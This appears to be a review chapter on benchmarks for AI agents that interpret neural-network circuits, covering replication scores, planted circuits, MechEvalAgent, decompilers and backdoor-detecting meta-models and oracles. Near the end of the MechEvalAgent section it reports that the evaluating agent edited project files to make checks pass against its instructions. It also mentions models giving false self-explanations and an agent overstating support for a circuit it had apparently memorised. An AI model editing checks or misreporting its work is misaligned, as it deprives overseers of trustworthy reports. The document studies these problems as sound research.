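Researchers disagree about how strongly a failure on planted models counts against a method. *InterpBench* treats its models as an easy case, on the view that a method that cannot find their circuits will not work on large language models either. Lindner and colleagues note that some methods might depend on features that real models have and compiled models lack. The models in *InterpBench*, for example, have small gradients, which could make a method fail for this reason. Failure on a planted model is a good reason to doubt a method, but it is worth checking whether the model's construction caused the failure.

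Success on these models is harder to extend to large models, because every planted algorithm is one that somebody had already thought of. Tracr handles an instruction with two discrete inputs by giving its MLP layer an entry for every possible pair, so a compiled network for addition modulo 113 would probably contain a table with 12,769 entries. Networks trained on this task instead place the numbers on circles and multiply cosines, which nobody had planned. The indirect-object analysis found heads that lower the score of the right answer and heads that take over when others are missing, and InterpBench's simplified version of the circuit includes neither. Each InterpBench model also performs a single task, so an agent never has to separate the circuit it is looking for from others that share the same heads. Testing whether an agent recognizes a mechanism that nobody designed requires naturally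 trained models, and scoring the agent on those requires either an answer key from hand analysis or a measure that needs no answer key.

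## Scoring agents against known explanations

A few lines of code can compare two lists of heads, but somebody has to judge whether two written explanations agree. For example, a hand analysis might describe a head as copying the name it attends to, while an agent writes that the head predicts who will receive a gift. *FIND* (2023) was an early attempt to make that judgment routine. It is a collection of functions that researchers wrote: mathematical functions, operations on strings of text, and synthetic neurons, which respond to words related to a concept. An agent cannot look inside a function, so it chooses inputs, reads the outputs, and then describes the function in code or in words. Researchers score the code by comparing its outputs with the original function's, and they trained a language model to score the descriptions.

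In an example from MIT, an agent notices that a synthetic neuron responds strongly to "car", tests planes and boats, and concludes that the neuron responds to road transport but not to air or sea travel. The correct answer is ground transportation, which also includes trains. The agents did better than existing methods but failed to describe almost half of the functions they were tested on accurately. They usually found the general behavior but missed the regions where the researchers had added noise or exceptions, probably because they tried too few inputs there. Their accuracy rose significantly when the researchers gave them relevant inputs to start from.

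*FIND* concluded that language models alone were unlikely to automate even high-level interpretability reliably. That conclusion was about the models of 2023, and much better ones have come out since. But the design of *FIND* is still limited, because it tests whether an agent knows the function, not the mechanism. Testing for the mechanism requires known answers about the parts of a network, and published circuits are the obvious source.

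### Replicating six published analyses

A *replication test* scores an agent by its agreement with a published human explanation. Haklay and colleagues ran one on six circuits.

| Task | Model | Components | Published groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
| Indirect object | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLP layers | 2 |
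| Acronyms | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Colored objects | GPT-2 medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Entity tracking | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

In the colored-objects task, the prompt lists things such as a blue pencil and a black necklace and asks what color one of them is. In entity tracking, the prompt puts objects in boxes and asks what one box contains. The answer key for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small leaves out the eight backup name movers, whose membership is uncertain.

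The agent receives the list of components, so the test covers circuit explanation but not localization. It studies each component separately, starting with 20 example prompts and, for ten of them, ready-made results showing where the head attends and which words its output favors according to the logit lens. In each round, it then interprets the latest results, writes down several hypotheses, and requests experiments that might tell them apart. It can look up attention patterns, apply the logit lens, and run activation patching, and it may write new prompts for any of these.

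For head 9.9, one of the name movers in GPT-2 small, the agent proposed five hypotheses after seeing the first results. One was that the head picks the recipient of an act of giving, another that it picks whichever person isn't acting, and a third that it favors names early in the sentence. To tell these hypotheses apart, the agent wrote sentences in which people talk or listen instead of giving, others with the names in a different order, and others with three people. The agent needed an average of 4.5 rounds per component. Once it had described every component in a circuit, Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind the agent, grouped the components by function.

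GPT-5 acted as the judge. It read one of the agent's descriptions along with the published descriptions of all the groups in that circuit, and picked the published one that matched best. Haklay and colleagues calculated three scores. *Component functionality accuracy* is the share of components whose description the judge matched to the right published group. *Cluster functionality accuracy* does the same for the agent's own groups:

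accuracy = (1/*m*) Σ (correctly assigned components in group *j*) / (size of group *j*)

where the sum runs over the agent's *m* groups. Suppose the agent puts four heads in a group and describes them as copying the right name. If the judge matches this description to the name movers and three of the four heads really are name movers, the group scores 75%. *Component assignment accuracy* ignores the descriptions and asks only whether the agent grouped the right components together. If the published groups are {a, b, c} and {d, e}, and the agent's groups are {a, b} and {c, d, e}, the best pairing of groups puts four of the five components in the right place, which gives 80%.

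The researchers compared the agent with a much simpler system. This baseline ran the same tools once on ten prompts, patched with ten random prompts from the task, and gave all the results to Claude Opus 4.1, which wrote its descriptions in one pass. The agent made 6,382 tool calls over three runs of every task but scored about the same as the baseline. Both did fairly well, but neither consistently matched the published explanations.

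The simplest reading is that agents don't gain much from choosing their own experiments, but the scores may be too coarse to show a benefit. The judge always picks one of the published descriptions, so the agent's description only has to be closer to the right one than to the others. In Greater-Than, one published group contains all the MLP layers and the other contains all the heads, so a component's type is enough to identify its group. In entity tracking, 40 of the 64 heads belong to a group called value fetchers, so an agent that gave every head that label would score 63%.

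Forced choices also hide errors. In its final description, the agent wrote that head 9.9 identifies the person who has not acted and promotes that person's name. A judge choosing among the six published groups would presumably pick the name movers, which is correct. But in the published account, earlier heads identify which name to ignore, a step the agent attributed to head 9.9. The agent also concluded that the head encodes position rather than the identity of a name, although it had found that the head's output favors one particular name with a probability near 1. The grading scheme cannot deduct points for either mistake.

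### When the published answer is doubtful

Haklay and colleagues examined disagreements between the agent and published explanations, and found that the agent sometimes had the better evidence. For example, one published analysis calls head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, which attends to the token before the current one. The agent's experiments did not show this pattern consistently. When the researchers ran the head on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of cases. That is far more often than chance, so the label has some basis, but an agent would have good reason not to use it. Scoring against the published analysis would still count that agent's description as an error.

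The value fetchers are a larger problem because they make up most of their circuit. According to the published analysis, these 40 heads attend to the object in the right box and copy it to the end of the sentence. When the researchers tested each head on 500 examples, only 12 of the 40 attended most strongly to the right object more than half the time. For five heads, the logit lens ranked a wrong object from the prompt first in more than half of the examples. Head 24.5 attended most strongly to the right object in 17% of examples, and the logit lens ranked a wrong one first in 66%.

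The 40 heads may still fetch the value together, so the published label could be right about the group but misleading about many of its members. A replication test scores the agent on each head, which treats the group label as 40 separate claims that nobody had checked. Some labels also apply only at one position in the text. The entity-tracking analysis lists head 11.23 under three different roles, so an agent that finds one of them is only partly correct.

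Haklay and colleagues found the doubtful labels with only a few hundred examples and some standard measurements. Anyone building an answer key from published circuits could check every head this way in advance, then drop the labels that fail or accept more than one answer for them. This takes far less work than a new hand analysis, but it can catch a bad label only if its claim is simple and measurable.

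### Memory

An agent can also match the published explanation by recalling the paper from its model's training data. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the indirect-object circuit, without experiments or web access, it correctly placed every head in five of the six groups and added only two wrong ones. GPT-5 recalled the circuit less accurately, naming two of the three name movers but describing two duplicate token heads as previous-token heads. The judge's memory matters less than the agent's because the judge is given the published descriptions.

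The researchers warn that memorization is easy to miss. While analyzing the circuit, Claude never mentioned that it recognized the task, and most of its explanations avoided the paper's terms, though the one-pass system once used the phrase "name mover" for head 9.9. Neither system reproduced the published explanation perfectly, even though Claude could recite most of it, so an imperfect score is not evidence that an agent worked out the answer itself.

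Models can also guess well about circuits they don't remember. Claude said it did not recognize the entity-tracking circuit, but it still proposed a sequence of steps close to the published one: link each object to its box, find the box the question asks about, and copy its object to the end. Published circuits contain few kinds of roles, so a model that has read about them can choose among them. The agent also sees each head's layer number, which helps it guess because heads that write the answer are usually in late layers.

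To see how much Claude relied on its experiments, the researchers corrupted the results. For each tool, they made a scrambled copy of the true result by shuffling its values, then showed the agent a mixture:

shown result = (1 − *α*) × true result + *α* × scrambled result

At *α* = 0 the agent sees the truth, and at *α* = 1 only noise. The experiment covered seven values of *α* on the indirect-object task, with three random seeds each. Both systems' scores barely changed when *α* was below 0.7 and fell substantially above that.

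The drop at high noise rules out pure recitation, because an agent that only recited would score the same whatever the tools returned. The flat part of the curve is harder to interpret, because an agent that remembers the answer could ignore moderate noise, but so could an agent that doesn't remember it but reads the data carefully. Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to "Mary". At *α* = 0.7, "Mary" still gets 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 of the attention shown, and the scrambled copy adds 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 to some other word, which looks more important in a single sentence. If the shuffling differs between sentences, however, the false peak moves around while the right name keeps its share, so the pattern shows up over ten sentences. At *α* = 0.9 the right name's share is only 0.08, and the pattern is much harder to see.

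The drop also doesn't rule out a mixture of memory and evidence. An agent that already knows the six roles needs only enough evidence to pick one, which is much easier than discovering a role nobody has described to it, but noise would still hurt its performance. The agent's instructions were to base its conclusions only on experimental results, so it might follow misleading results even when it remembered better ones.

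To help settle the question, researchers could repeat the noise test on a circuit that Claude cannot recite and compare the curves. They could also give the agent false layer and head numbers. If the agent calls some other head a name mover because it is labeled 9.9, it is using its memory. Until someone runs such tests, a score on a famous circuit is an upper limit on what the agent could do with an unfamiliar one of the same difficulty.

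### Swapping heads

An *intrinsic score* avoids both problems because it is computed from the model's behavior rather than a human answer. Haklay and colleagues propose one that rates how well an agent has grouped the heads of a circuit. It is based on the idea that if two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's predictions.

They make the exchange in two parts. One part swaps the weights that determine where each head attends (the KQ weights, for "key" and "query"), and the other swaps the weights that determine what each head copies (the OV weights, for "output" and "value"). After each swap, they measure how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), a symmetric relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The distance between heads *h*₁ and *h*₂ is the average of the two effects:

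distance(*h*₁, *h*₂) = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

They averaged across 40 prompts per task. In the indirect-object circuit, head 10.0, a name mover, was closer to the other name movers than to heads in other groups.

A standard formula, the *silhouette score*, then rates a grouping. For each head,

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

where *a* is its average distance to the other heads in its group and *b* is its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. If *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.2, the head scores 0.5. The average over all heads lies between −1 and 1, and a high value means that heads in the same group are interchangeable and heads in different groups are not.

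The table gives the scores for the published groups, random groups, and the two systems. Greater-Than is missing because its heads form a single group, which leaves no second group to compare them with.

| Task | Random | Published | Agent, average | Agent, best run | One-pass, average | One-pass, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.21 |
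| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Colored objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.08 |

The published groups score higher than random ones on every task, which is good evidence that the score reflects something real about what heads do. They also beat the average of both systems on four of the five tasks. But 0.21 is low on a scale with a maximum of 1, and the published groups for colored objects score close to zero. Either those groups mix heads with different jobs, or swapping weights misses some of what the heads have in common.

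Haklay and colleagues also checked whether groupings that scored higher agreed better with the published groups. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the rank correlation was 0.74, which means the two measures agreed on which of two runs was better in about 87% of pairs, excluding ties. The correlation was between 0.32 and 0.51 on three other tasks and 0.03 on the Pythia version of the indirect-object task, where the score was no better than chance at picking the run closer to the published groups. The researchers suggest running an agent several times and keeping the highest-scoring grouping. This would have worked well for the GPT-2 small circuit but not for the Pythia one, and nobody can tell in advance which of the two a new circuit will resemble.

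The score also rates only the grouping, not the descriptions, so an agent that grouped the heads correctly but described every group wrongly would get full marks. It applies only to attention heads. Two heads that barely affect the task will count as similar whatever they do, since swapping them changes little. Heads in distant layers may do the same job on differently encoded inputs, and swapping their weights could then break both. Haklay and colleagues call the method a proof of concept, and so far it is better suited to choosing between several runs of one agent than to deciding whether to believe any of them.

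### Circuits that no paper describes

Khan and colleagues dealt with memorization by choosing circuits that nobody had written papers about. Their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, uses 84 InterpBench models, which gradient descent trained to follow known programs. The circuits contain 163 components, 120 of them MLP layers and 43 attention heads, or about two per circuit. The researchers traced each component back to the program step it carries out and wrote a short note on its role. They also gave it one of five labels:

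- an *indicator* detects a property of one input, such as whether a letter is "x";
- an *aggregator* summarizes several positions, for example as a count or an average;
- a *router* moves content from one position to another;
- a *mapper* transforms the value at each position separately;
- a *combiner* merges two or more signals.

The HyVE agent proposes a role for each component and writes code to test it. It can try up to three hypotheses per component and run its code up to five times at each stage. If it runs out of hypotheses, it keeps the last one as a tentative answer. It sees the five labels only after it has settled on a role in its own words. Finally, it describes the task that the whole circuit performs.

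The researchers ran HyVE with four language models. Two of them, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also judged the written answers, and the lower of their scores counted. Each judge scored its own task descriptions slightly higher than the other judge did, but both ranked the four models in the same order on task descriptions. The table gives percentages, with a partly correct role description counted as half.

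| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right label | 74 | 79 | 76 | 67 |
| Role description | 46 | 58 | 59 | 25 |
| Task description | 63 | 75 | 83 | 25 |
| Code ran without error | 52 | 93 | 80 | 62 |

The label scores are less impressive than they look. In this benchmark, only heads can be aggregators or routers, and only MLP layers can be indicators, mappers or combiners. Without running any experiments, a program could call every head an aggregator and every MLP layer a mapper and be right on 104 of the 163 components, or 64%. Qwen's 67% is hardly better. With 163 components, the gaps between the other three models could also be due to chance.

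The task descriptions have a similar weakness. HyVE sees five examples of the circuit's inputs and outputs, and is instructed to trust them if they conflict with what it found inside the model. It can therefore score well by guessing the function, as in *FIND*. The role descriptions are the best test of circuit explanation, and the strongest models earned just under 60% of the available credit on them.

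One partly correct answer, from HyVE, described the model that computes the running fraction of "x" in a text. HyVE correctly reported that a head in the second layer combines the marks from earlier positions into a fraction, but wrongly claimed that the head attends mostly to positions with an "x". The head attends to all earlier positions equally and averages their marks. An agent could still use this wrong account to predict the model's normal output perfectly. The mistake would matter only to someone who wanted to change the head or predict the effect of an intervention, so a judge has to read the description closely.

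Khan and colleagues also examined where HyVE went wrong. On a sample of 17 components, they rated from 0 to 2 how well each hypothesis followed from the agent's own observations. The three commercial models averaged 1.94. Qwen averaged 1.41, often because it started from a vague observation and added details it had not seen. The planned experiments scored lower. Two people rated from 0 to 2 whether each one would really test its hypothesis, and GPT-5.4 averaged 1.71, Gemini 1.41, Claude 1.24 and Qwen 0.71.

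GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but nearly half of its code failed, so it often had no usable result and left many components unresolved. Claude wrote reliable code but planned weaker tests. Most of the code failures were ordinary programming errors, such as arrays of the wrong shape, misused library functions, and positions off by one because the model's input starts with an extra token. Better software tools would fix many of these. A plan that tests the wrong thing is harder to fix, because the code still runs and returns a plausible number.

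### Adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B

All 84 circuits are small and researchers designed each one, so Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a naturally trained model, Meta's Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. Earlier work had located the components that the model uses to complete sums such as "A + B + C =" but had not explained each one. Khan and colleagues analyzed ten components by hand, using 99 sums that the model gets right.

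Three heads carry the three numbers to the end of the prompt. When the researchers zeroed the output of the head that carries A, accuracy fell from 100% to 19%. C also has two backup routes. Zeroing the first backup head alone lowered accuracy by only two percentage points. With the main head for C disabled, accuracy was 75%. Zeroing the first backup as well reduced it to 41%, and then zeroing the second reduced it to 12%. One MLP layer also contributes to the calculation, although its output does not point directly to the answer.

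The researchers kept the other four components as decoys, whose outputs seem to contain the answer even though the model doesn't need them. For the MLP layer with the strongest signal, the logit lens ranked the right answer among the top five words in 57% of the sums, but zeroing that layer lowered accuracy by only one point.

Three people rated the agents' role descriptions by majority vote. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight of the ten components correctly and two partly. GPT-5.4 got six right, three partly right and one wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro got one right, two partly right and seven wrong, often because it mistook decoy-like signals for causes. On the planted circuits, Gemini had written the best task descriptions and tied for the best role descriptions. One circuit with ten components is too small a sample to rank models, but Gemini's fall from first place to last suggests that scores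 on planted circuits may not carry over to natural ones, which contain backups and misleading signals that planted circuits mostly lack.

The loop worked as intended when Claude analyzed the second backup head. Claude first hypothesized that the head is the main carrier of C, but rejected this when removing the head caused no loss of accuracy. It then proposed that the head is a backup, removed it together with the two stronger heads for C, and saw a further large drop in accuracy. An agent limited to reading attention patterns would probably have stopped at the first hypothesis.

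Memorization is unlikely to explain these results, because the paper that located the circuit came out after the commercial models' reported training cutoffs and the detailed roles were new. It will be harder to rule out for later models, since the answers for all 84 planted circuits and the Llama circuit are now public on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. A hand analysis is a clean test only for models that finished training before it was published.

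The four models in this experiment appear to be the newest that anyone has scored on identifying the roles of circuit components. Haklay and colleagues tested only Claude Opus 4.1, from 2025. The closest evidence for later models comes from the experiment in which agents built on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 turned a handwritten Breakout network back into an exact program. That network is much cleaner than a circuit in Llama and has no decoys.

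### Checking the work as well as the answer

Most of these scores measure only the final answer, and the experiments show that this reveals little about how a system reached it. Haklay and colleagues' agent tested its ideas on sentences it had never seen, including one about a company and its client, to check whether head 9.9 responds only to people. The one-pass system could not run such tests, yet it scored about the same.

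Khan and colleagues removed HyVE's testing stage and passed its first hypothesis straight to the final report. Scores for role descriptions fell by only one to seven percentage points, depending on the model. They also ran Claude Code on 31 of the circuits without HyVE's fixed procedure. Claude Code and HyVE both scored 76.7% on task descriptions. But in 12 of the 31 cases, Claude Code only observed the model without intervening, and in four it inferred the task from the examples without loading the model. Someone who relied on the answer score would trust those four reports as much as the others, which would be a mistake on a network with no answer key.

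Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built a system to examine the work itself. They call it MechEvalAgent, and it is the finished version of the agent that Tan, one of the researchers, described in 2025. It uses Claude Code and receives the plan, code, data and report of a research project. It checks three things:

1. *Coherence* means that the code follows the plan, and that the recorded results support the conclusions.
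2. *Reproducibility* means that the code runs, and that a fresh session of the same model can get the same results from the plan and code. This session never sees the report, so it can't copy the conclusions.
3. *Generalizability* means that the finding also holds for another model, new data or a related task. The agent has three tries to find a suitable case.

Bai and colleagues applied it to 30 projects. In ten, an AI agent had tried to replicate known results, including the indirect-object circuit, modular addition and the networks that pick the largest number. In another ten, an agent had investigated open questions, such as how a model recognizes sarcasm. The last ten were published projects by people. One expert reviewed each project with the same checklist.

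The replication of the indirect-object circuit shows what an answer score can miss. The agent's report concluded that its results "strongly" supported the expected circuit. But in the agent's own test, the circuit kept −4.2% of the model's logit difference, so the circuit alone slightly favored the wrong name. The researchers suspect that the agent remembered the published conclusion. A judge who compared the report with the published analysis might well have given it a high score. In a replication of the acronym circuit, the agent reported a correlation of 0.66 without saying that it had used only the first 20 examples. MechEvalAgent got 0.72 on the full data. The agent had not exaggerated its result, but a reader of the report could not have known what the number measured.

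MechEvalAgent agreed with the human experts on more than 80% of the checks. It found 67 of the 87 failures the experts found and reported 51 others. When the researchers gave it only the written report, or let it read the code but not run it, agreement fell to about 45% on average.

The 51 additional failures call for some caution. The three experts rated the system's judgments above 4.7 out of 5, but they helped build the system, and each project had a single reviewer. The system ran three times on every project and recorded a failure if any run found one, which raises the count of both real and false failures. Some of the disagreements are minor, such as whether copied blocks of code count as redundant.

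More than 90% of the 30 projects failed at least one reproducibility check, so a single failure is weak evidence that an explanation is false. Passing does not prove that an explanation is true either. The interventions that supported the coset account of the permutation networks would have passed a reproducibility check, but they gave similar results on a network where that account could not hold. A test with known circuits can check the process to find reports that the evidence does not support, and compare explanations with the known circuits to find those that are wrong despite sound experiments.

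Judging the process is also harder than judging the answer, even for people. Khan and colleagues measured agreement between two human raters beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement. The raters reached 0.83 on role descriptions but only 0.37 on whether a planned experiment would test its hypothesis. Rewarding good process in training would require a more reliable judgment than that.

In early runs, the evaluating agent, MechEvalAgent, sometimes edited the project's files to make a check pass, although its instructions forbade this. The researchers nearly eliminated the problem by restricting its access to the files and tightening the instructions. Tan said in his talk that nobody yet knows how to evaluate such an evaluator. Known circuits could help, because researchers could plant faults in a correct replication, such as a missing ablation or a conclusion that contradicts the data, and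 count how many the evaluator finds.

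## Training agents on known mechanisms

A test score becomes a training signal when it is used to choose which of a model's attempts to reinforce. *Reinforcement learning* lets a model try a task many times and makes high-scoring attempts more likely. *Supervised learning* trains the model to reproduce correct answers. Both strengthen whatever produces a good score, and a model can often score well without investigating anything, by taking shortcuts that depend on where the score comes from.

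| Signal | What goes in | What earns the reward | How to earn it without an investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | Circuits that people worked out and published | Naming the published heads or roles | Remember the answer, or repeat one that never changes |
| Planted answers | Networks that researchers built to follow a known rule | Reproducing the rule | Recognize the network, or traces of how it was made |
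| Measured effects | Any network, with no answer key | Choosing components whose ablation has the right effect | Exploit quirks of the ablation, or keep far too many components |

### Decompilers trained on planted programs

Planted mechanisms are the easiest ground truth to produce in bulk, because software can generate both the program and the network that implements it. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) generated random RASP programs and compiled them with Tracr into about 533,000 small transformers. They then trained a decompiler, a network that takes in a transformer's weight matrices, to write out the original program of 5 to 12 lines one piece at a time.

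On 1,000 new transformers, 73% of the decompiler's programs computed the same function as the original, and 26% matched it exactly. The published figure of more than 30% exact matches comes from a different test, in which the decompiler was given the correct beginning of the program before predicting each piece. In one pair that matched in function but not exactly, one program took the absolute value of a count and the other replaced negative values with zero, which gives the same result because counts are never negative. A reward for exact matches would penalize such an answer.

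The 73% probably overstates how well the decompiler reads weights. In a sample of 10,000 of the generated programs, about 60% gave the same outputs as another program in the dataset, and about 5% had identical code. Many test programs must therefore have computed the same function as a program in the training data. The decompiler also had about a thousand times as many parameters as the transformers it decompiled.

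In the master's thesis *Inverse Tracr*, Baker (2023) trained decompilers on three increasingly realistic kinds of transformer. The first came straight from the compiler. The second had a compressed residual stream, but all its other weights were still compiled. The third was trained entirely by gradient descent, starting from random weights, to match the output of each block of the compiled version.

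| Transformers | Program pieces right (%) | Programs more than 90% right (%) | Programs entirely right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled | 73.0 | 13.3 | 0.4 |
| Compressed | 66.4 | 5.5 | 0.3 |
| Trained from a random start | 60.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

A decompiler that ignored the weights would still get some pieces right by learning which instructions are common, so 60% may reflect little reading of the weights. Smaller training sets, as well as greater realism, could explain the decline, since Baker had hundreds of thousands of compiled transformers but only 150,000 compressed ones and 71,000 trained from a random start. The compressed ones alone took about 20,000 hours of processor time. Planting a known answer takes very little computation in a compiled network, but much more as the networks come to resemble ordinary ones.

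The decompiler for compressed transformers also memorized its training examples, and shrinking it from 377 million parameters to 10 million reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Baker believes that randomness in the compression gave every network unique features, which let the decompiler recognize a network and recall its program without working out what the weights do. Adding heavy noise to the inputs, hiding some of them at random and training more slowly stopped the memorization for the compressed transformers.

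Decompiling a naturally trained network may not require a trained decompiler. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, rewrote small trained transformers as RASP programs and used interventions to find a small part of each program that was sufficient on its own. They often recovered simple programs from transformers that had learned to handle inputs longer than those in training. Such programs could eventually provide ground truth for naturally trained networks, although more than one program may be sufficient for the same network.

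### Shortcuts through the weights

A decompiler is one kind of *meta-model*, a network that takes another network's weights as input. Meta-models can also do simpler tasks, such as detecting a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular input triggers. *Detecting Backdoors with Meta-Models* (Langosco, Alex and colleagues, 2023) trained a meta-model on about 4,000 image networks, some clean and some with backdoors. It was correct in more than 99% of cases when the triggers came from the same distribution as those in training, and it had some success with other kinds of triggers.

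High accuracy of this sort doesn't show what the meta-model has learned to recognize. Atkinson (2024) ran two tests that bear on this in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*. In one, Atkinson retrained the last layers of an image network 60,000 times, each time to pick out one of a thousand classes, such as a breed of dog. A meta-model that read only the retrained weights named the right class for 71.3% of new networks.

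Atkinson then trained a few networks to recognize two classes each. If the meta-model could infer what the weights do, its top two guesses should have been those two classes. Its guesses included at least one of the classes for 28.8% of the networks and both for 1.4%. Both figures are far above chance, but the meta-model lost much of its skill after a small change to the task.

In the second test, Atkinson shuffled the neurons in a layer without moving their connections to match. This destroys what a network does but keeps the overall statistics of its weights. The meta-model still named the original class much more often than chance, so it relied partly on those statistics. Its accuracy fell as Atkinson shuffled more layers, so it did not rely on them alone. Anyone training an interpretability agent on planted networks could run the same check, because an agent that gives the same explanation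 for a working network and a scrambled copy is not explaining how the network works.

Getting enough example networks is a problem even for simple questions. In another experiment, a meta-model needed more than 100,000 example networks to learn to distinguish well between 5,000-parameter networks that accept any string of a's and those that accept only strings with an even number of a's.

### Training an agent to choose its own tests

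Decompilers and meta-models process a network in one pass, while an interpretability agent has to choose experiments. In *Learning Interpretable Code Explanations of LLM Behavior*, Tey and Jiang trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on a simplified version of this task. In each of up to five turns, the model picks inputs to a hidden Python program, sees the outputs and proposes a program of its own. Its reward is the share of test cases on which its final program agrees with the hidden one.

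After training on 96 hidden programs, the agent's average score on 11 others rose from 28% to 61%, and its score improved on every one. It also began testing boundary cases, such as zero and empty lists, and using later turns to check particular guesses. The researchers counted the best of the five turns for each program, which raises both averages. Still, the experiment is good evidence that training on known answers can teach a model to choose better tests, since no one showed it which inputs to try.

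One of the agent's lowest scores, 45%, was on a program that converts marks to letter grades. The models Tey and Jiang trained tended to get this program's structure right but its cutoffs wrong, for example by placing the line between A and B at 90 instead of 93. Because 90 is a familiar cutoff, the models may have relied on what grading programs usually look like.

The reward in this experiment depends only on outputs, so the clock and pizza algorithms would score the same. Tey and Jiang present their explanations as accounts of behavior and make no claim about internals. This training could teach experimental habits that circuit work also needs, such as looking for edge cases, but training agents to explain circuits requires a reward that depends on the mechanism.

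### Language models that answer questions about a network

A language model can learn to answer questions in ordinary words about weights it reads as input. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) first tried to teach a 3-billion-parameter model to work out a tiny transformer's output from its weights. Accuracy on the MLP layer stopped at 45% because the model had learned to read the layer's input instead of doing the calculation. The MLP layer adds its result to its input, so the input is still visible in the output, and a classifier that ignored the layer's weights got 45.1%.

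Kabra and colleagues solved this by splitting the calculation into five steps. The language model performed only the multiplications by weight matrices, and ordinary code did the rest. Together they predicted the outputs of unseen transformers with 99% accuracy. Accuracy alone would not have revealed the shortcut, since 45% is well above the 10% that guessing gives. The researchers found it by checking how well a model could do without the weights, which is an easy test to run for any reward of this kind.

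In the second stage, Kabra and colleagues trained a language model, the oracle, to diagnose faults. They generated about 4,400 small transformers with ten kinds of deliberate but harmless flaw, such as a single token that dominates the output, and trained the oracle to answer 17 questions about them, for example whether a transformer has dead neurons. None of these transformers had a backdoor. They then tested the oracle on 100 new transformers, half of them with backdoors. It gave a randomly chosen backdoored transformer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one 93% of the time for a standard kind of backdoor and 81% of the time for a mixture of four kinds, compared with 50% for guessing.

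This is one of the clearer cases of training on known flaws carrying over to unseen ones, but the researchers write that the oracle detects statistical signs that go along with backdoors, not the backdoor's mechanism. Its weakest result, 74%, was on backdoors whose trigger mostly bypasses attention, where the usual signs are faint. At the setting that caught 94% of standard backdoors, it also flagged 20% of clean transformers. Calculating a network's outputs is the skill closest to following its computation, but it mostly didn't help the oracle spot flaws. Starting the oracle from the parts that had learned this skill made it worse overall, with 73% against 81% for a fresh start.

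The transformers in these experiments have about 2,000 parameters. For larger networks, a capable model without special training does poorly when given only the weights. Goworek and colleagues' experiments with GPT-6 Astra included spotting which of two small language models had a backdoor. In a harder version of the task, Astra had to choose between two adapters (small sets of weights that customize a larger model), one of which made the model insert malicious links or refuse every request. Astra chose correctly in 30 of 64 attempts, about chance, and never identified the trigger or the behavior.

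Other researchers train language models to read *activations*, the internal vectors that a network produces while processing a particular text. Kabra and colleagues describe the main examples. LatentQA, from 2024, trains a language model to answer free-form questions about another model's activations. Activation Oracles, from 2025, extend this to a wide mix of training tasks. Training on more varied tasks improved performance on new ones. On several auditing tasks, the best oracles matched other methods that use a model's internals. One of these tasks was detecting emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in general. *Meta-Models* (2024) similarly trains on tasks such as recognizing emotions and languages, then tests on detecting lies.

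The labels in this work are things like the language of a text or whether a model has picked up a bad disposition. Researchers can collect them in large numbers because nobody has to know how the model works inside. The results show that the skill carries over to new questions about content and behavior, but because the labels don't describe mechanisms, it remains open whether the skill would carry over to an unfamiliar mechanism. An activation oracle's report that a model is "thinking about Mary" does not identify the attention heads that supplied that information. Kabra and colleagues add that these methods need a specific input to examine, so they can miss a behavior whose trigger nobody has tried.

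A model can also learn to explain itself. Diff Interpretation Tuning, a 2025 method that Kabra and colleagues mention, trains models to describe in words how further training has changed their weights. Correct descriptions are easy to supply because whoever did the further training knows what it taught. But the method rewards agreement with the supplied description, whatever the model is doing. The *Pando* models that learned to give false reasons, for example, still followed their planted rules. Self-explanations therefore need an outside check before anyone can use them as evidence, and models trained on known rules are a good way to measure how often they fail.

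### Rewarding the effect of an ablation

Training on measured effects requires no answer key, so only computing time limits the number of training problems. Khadka used measured effects to train an agent that cuts GPT-2 small down to a circuit. The agent is a small network, not a language model, and it learns only localization. An automatic method, EAP-IG, first estimates the importance of all of the roughly 32,000 connections and keeps the top 3,000. The agent then removes connections in batches of up to 30, for at most 150 steps. Its reward grows as the circuit shrinks, with a penalty when faithfulness falls below a target. The agent receives each connection's estimated importance and the layers and types of component that the connection joins, but not the heads' numbers, so it can't memorize a list of heads.

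Khadka trained the agent on variants of the indirect-object, Greater-Than and Docstring tasks, then tested it on seven behaviors it had not seen, including gendered pronouns, acronyms, subject-verb agreement and country capitals. To find out whether a general skill had carried over, Khadka trained both this agent and one starting from scratch on each new behavior, giving the one starting from scratch more than twice as long. Its circuits were still 1.3 to 3.3 times as large, usually at equal or lower faithfulness. The earlier training evidently made the first agent better at pruning.

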